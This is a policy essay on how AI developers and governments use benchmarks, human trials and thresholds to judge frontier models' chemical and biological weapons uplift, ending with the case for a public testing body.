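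A benchmark's format can hide progress between models. OpenAI's report used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did say which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But someone who read only the report would have seen no improvement. OpenAI could have warned, without endangering anyone, that the easier format might have reached its limit.

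The three reports predate STREAM, so their grades can't show whether companies follow it. They were also among the most detailed reports of their time. Grading them involved some judgement, but two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. Nobody appears to have published a later version of the standard or used it to grade newer reports.

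Some newer reports contain details of the kind STREAM requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states which virology questions Reflection left out, and Meta states which LAB-Bench questions it ran both with and without software tools. Both examples show that a company can report such details without revealing a question, though neither shows that STREAM caused the improvement.

### Secrecy and accountability

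Misuse and contamination are both serious reasons for secrecy. A developer can publish a withheld detail later, but it can't take back an answer key that people have copied or remove questions from other companies' training data. A cautious developer might therefore prefer withholding too much to publishing too much. It may also be unable to tell which details are safe, since facts that are harmless individually can be useful to an attacker in combination.

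Ho and Berg accept part of this argument but doubt that it explains everything companies leave out. Their main example is that Anthropic did not report the range of the scale used in its acquisition trial. They add that reports often fail to say how evaluators elicited answers, whether that effort was sufficient, or who carried out the red teaming. Publishing some elicitation methods in detail could help an attacker, but publishing a general description or the graders' qualifications would not.

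They also point to the developers' incentives. A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards that cost money and annoy customers, so it could benefit from testing too little or reporting less than it found. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Neither paper shows that an AI developer has deliberately deceived the public as those companies did, but the examples are a reason readers might want more than a company's assurance.

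Ho and Berg would put more trust in outside evaluators, such as government institutes, RAND and SecureBio. Under rules meant to earn that trust, SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on its findings, discloses any funding and publishes its own reports. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

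Outside evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions for one week in April 2026. It writes many of the tests it runs, and it decides what is too hazardous to publish partly by using BioTIER, another of its own benchmarks. It also consults academics, civil society and governments on these decisions, but a second evaluator with access to the same questions would be a stronger check than any statement of principles.

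Researchers outside the companies can also withhold details. Ackerman and colleagues say that in their earlier experiments, AI models gave large amounts of operational help in biological attack scenarios, and they cite this as a reason to test more than biology. They do not describe the experiments because of security concerns and non-disclosure obligations. Readers can't tell how much of the secrecy is due to each reason, nor can they judge the evidence. A statement from an independent reviewer who had seen the experiments would have made the claim more credible without revealing the scenarios.

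The strongest arguments for secrecy apply to answers, detailed rubrics, ordered task lists and unredacted transcripts, but not to the range of a scale, the number of questions, the margin of error or the rule for interpreting a score. Ho and Berg's complaint is therefore persuasive for many of the details readers most need, even if companies are right to keep the tests private.

Pressure for openness can expose the companies that publish more to more criticism. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's fivefold cut-off only because Anthropic had published it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described ten biological evaluations, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any biological evaluations. If reviewers graded every major developer against the same list, a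 company that published nothing would get the lowest score instead of escaping criticism.

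## How developers and governments act on the scores

Before each release, a developer has to decide which safeguards a model needs. Ho and Berg's rule that a low score is reassuring and a high score ambiguous is the best available guide to using benchmarks for this. The rule holds because a benchmark usually measures an ability that a helpful model would need, such as finding a fault in a laboratory procedure. A model without that ability is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work, but one that has it may still give bad advice at another stage, or the beginner may be unable to use good advice.

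A low score is reassuring only if it reflects a lack of ability, rather than weak prompting or refusals, and if the attack in question depends on the ability tested. A model that fails a virology test, for example, could still help someone plan a radiological attack.

How a developer should respond to an ambiguous score depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model without protection would do 100 times as much harm as adding filters to a harmless one. If the filters work, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the only available precaution were to withhold the model, and this did 30 times as much harm as adding filters, the chance would have to exceed 30%. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger may therefore have good reason to add filters and still not know whether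 to withhold the model.

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons. In a statement that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It did not claim that Opus 4 could provide such help. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached even Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds.

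Anthropic based its decision to add protections to Opus 4 on ten kinds of evidence. The acquisition trial and two expert red-teaming exercises relied on people. The other seven were sets of questions or tasks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. By Ho and Berg's rule, these sets could have settled the matter only if Opus 4 had done badly on them. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified.

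OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI's policy uses biological tests for both kinds of weapon, the rating is little evidence of the system's capability in chemistry.

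Both decisions were reasonable precautions, but they are of little use for tracking a trend. "Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and could apply equally to a model just below the threshold and one far above it.

### Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite

In January 2026, Amazon concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below its CBRN threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift beyond public tools and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model can therefore provide uplift and remain below the threshold, so Amazon could judge Nova safe to release with extra filters despite finding radiological uplift.

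The human study appears to have mattered most in Amazon's assessment of Nova. It had nearly 800 participants, and Amazon relied on it for its verdict in each of the four domains. Amazon does not give a benchmark score that would have changed its decision. It describes Nova's WMDP results as typical of leading language models, which compares Nova with other models but not with any level of danger.

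The consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the study, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* also lists it as the independent auditor for CBRN. A different auditor would have been a stronger check. Amazon writes that the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirmed that its safety systems worked, which suggests that participants used the model with at least some safeguards in place. If so, the results describe the product as released and don't show how much the model could have helped without those safeguards.

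### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, it puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. The policy still has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

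Question sets suit CB-1 better than CB-2, because much of the knowledge involved in CB-1 is established and experts can agree on the answers. CB-2 depends on judgement about unsolved problems, so it is hard to write an answer key.

### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5. It released the same model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. For CB-1, it ran three existing automated tests: a series of long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a test of whether the model could get past the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed it and applied the corresponding protections.

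Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary protections, it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes sense for a release decision, since crossing the threshold would not change what the company does. But people following the trend still need the scores, and they may get fewer of them as models become more dangerous.

The decision on CB-2 was harder, and it relied mainly on small groups of experts:

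- Five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models.
- Ten chemists with doctorates worked alone on a task about new chemical agents. Seven had the model and three had only the internet.
- Six biologists with doctorates, paired with language-model experts, spent 16 hours on a beneficial biological problem. Independent experts judged whether their strategies were as good as those of world-leading specialists.

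Anthropic also ran two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. One, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, had a baseline of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Each ABC-Bench baseline used only nine to thirteen experts. But the RNA test covers one kind of design problem, and a specialist's contribution to a weapons project would be much broader.

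Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it considered this judgement much less clear than for its earlier models. It found the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success, and could perhaps replace a leading expert in a few areas.

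This decision also rests on something the model did badly, which can be reassuring. However, experts identified the weakness by judgement, and the groups were too small to show how often it would cause a project to fail. The control group in the chemistry trial had only three people, so one unusually able or unlucky person could have skewed its results.

The chemical results also cast doubt on using biological tests to assess both kinds of weapon. Expert red teamers rated the model's help in chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating in biology. They and the trial participants also found arithmetic errors, estimates that changed when they asked again, and overoptimistic plans. Some plans looked plausible on paper but required solving physical and production problems that the model could not solve.

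Anthropic added new restrictions even though it had judged the model below CB-2. Filters on Fable 5 detect requests for advanced biological research, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model answers them instead. Vetted users can apply for fuller access. Anthropic rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. It acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the model's weights.

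### Decisions that rely on an earlier model

Anthropic made some later decisions largely by comparison with Mythos 5. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and judged that its chemical and biological risk was no greater than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

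Comparisons like these save a lot of expert time, and benchmarks suit them because both models can be given the same questions. But any error in the earlier decision carries over to the later one. If Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Anthropic thought, a finding that Opus 5 is no worse would be little evidence that it is safe.

Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic again judged that it did not cross CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but criticizes the decision for relying on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

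The reviewers raise a more technical concern, that people had a larger budget than the model on the RNA test. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The reviewers price the tokens at $50 and a participant's time at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 in all, which is 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens. They put the human advantage at 2 to 10 times, perhaps because they also counted the processor.

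A comparison can be fair without equal spending, and an expert's pay is a poor guide to how much computing a model needs. The model's budget still matters because the test supports a finding that the model lacks sufficient ability, and a low score is less reassuring if a larger budget would have raised it. Anthropic could settle this by running the test with several budgets and publishing how the score changes.

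The reviewers' most serious objection is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological assessment, although it had let outsiders assess a similar version of the model for other risks. They propose that an outside body see all the private evidence, question the company and publish its own conclusion. SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

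### Why the decisions cannot be compared

Amazon and Anthropic both placed a model below a threshold in 2026, but the two verdicts have very little in common:

| | Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Who receives the help | A non-expert | People with basic technical training (CB-1) or a well-resourced team (CB-2) |
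| What the help must achieve | Reliable production and use of a weapon | Significant help (CB-1) or replacement of a leading specialist (CB-2) |
| Main human evidence | A study of nearly 800 people | Expert red teaming and trials with small groups |
| Model used in the human trials | Apparently with some safeguards | Without safeguards |

The uplift Amazon found was radiological, so it would not count towards either of Anthropic's thresholds. A model that significantly helped science graduates but left most of them unable to finish a weapon could reach Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and stay below Amazon's. A model that one developer calls "above threshold" is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one that another developer calls "below threshold".

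Companies' safeguards are also a poor common measure. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a risk, Amazon added filters to a model it had judged safe, and Anthropic restricted Fable 5 although the underlying model had not crossed CB-2. All three steps may have been sensible, but counting them as threshold crossings would produce a false trend.

Scores would be easier to compare if companies ran their models on each other's tests, which they rarely do. Ho and Berg give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini. It was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how it would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial. A very capable model may therefore be tested less thoroughly just because of which company made it.

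Sharing every private test would take a lot of work. If five developers each have their own test, comparing one model from each on all the tests takes 25 runs, whereas a single common test would take five. The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest to a common test because several developers report results on it, but they use different versions, subsets and prompts. A common test would need someone to set those conditions and keep them constant.

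### Who could run a shared test

The UK AI Security Institute has done both kinds of testing that a baseline requires, on models and on people. It tests the most powerful models before release, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. It assessed five models from major developers in May 2024, according to Ho and Berg, and later measured how much models help novices write laboratory protocols. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models.

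The institute's extra £120 million is meant to pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the exchange rate in Reid's article, that is about $160 million, enough for roughly 85 laboratory trials at $1.9 million each, the figure METR gives for Active Site's trial. The institute also has many other risks to study, including cyberattacks, but money should not be the main obstacle to a shared test.

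In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government's partnership with Scale AI on DualChem has covered far more models than a developer normally includes in a safety report, and RAND has covered more than 30 across several analyses. Repeating either exercise with the same questions and conditions would show how scores change over time as well as how companies compare.

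Companies could instead share tests through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. This might be quicker to arrange, because the members already have the models and many of the questions. But the companies being tested would control how hard the test was and which results the public saw. An industry body could reasonably pay for questions and agree on prompting rules, while an outside organisation scored the results.

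### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists the lab's first tasks as earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It does not mention testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, funded separately from the AI Security Institute.

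OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in credits and model access, not cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's half includes computing and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's half also includes technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may provide access to its models.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, but this support would be a problem if the lab also judged its supporters' models. A company could reduce its help after an unwelcome result, and the public might suspect pressure even if there were none. These risks are a good reason to leave the scoring to the AI Security Institute.

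The lab could still contribute to a benchmark without having to decide whether a model was safe to release. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory, whose staff may know which steps are difficult in practice. It will also use AI models for real biological research, so it could notice when they can do work that existing tests don't cover.

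### The case for a public body

A public body could keep using the same secret questions, store an open-weight model as a fixed reference, and test new control groups as the internet changes. A company has less reason to pay for this because the benefit comes from comparing its models with its rivals' models. Governments can also employ people with the security clearances that nuclear testing requires, and a public body doesn't lose sales when a model needs stronger safeguards.

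Lack of access is the most serious objection. Ho and Berg note that outside evaluators often can't test the latest models before release, and that developers may find it simpler to do the testing themselves. A baseline that leaves out one leading company could miss the most capable model of the year. Access is less of a problem for open-weight models, which a public body can download and test without permission, even if the company publishes no biological evaluations. The public body could at least test hosted models after release, but the results would come too late to affect the decision to release them, and refusals might hide some of the models' ability.

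A government could also keep too much secret. Security agencies may prefer to publish nothing, and a company may demand anonymity in return for giving early access to its models. An agreement made before testing could require the body to publish each model's name, total score, margin of error and refusal rate while keeping the questions and answers private. Without such an agreement, the body might produce a good baseline that only ministers could use.

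Slowness is a problem for human trials, but much less so for benchmarks. Anthropic released at least four models between June and September 2026, while Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Ho and Berg suggest running in-depth studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. If each study took a little over a year, three would sometimes run at once, occupying about 12 staff. An institute could manage that and run the question set on every model released in the meantime. The studies' results would still arrive too late for many release decisions, but they would show whether the scores used in those decisions were tracking actual uplift.

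A public body may also have its own interests. Reid describes Britain as trying to become an "honest broker" in AI, but the same government funds AI companies and wants them to invest in the country. The technology industry has also lobbied for the institute, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British trade association techUK, welcomes the extra money that techUK had asked for. Industry support may make cooperation easier, but it is a reason to have a second body, perhaps the American centre, run the same test on some of the same models.
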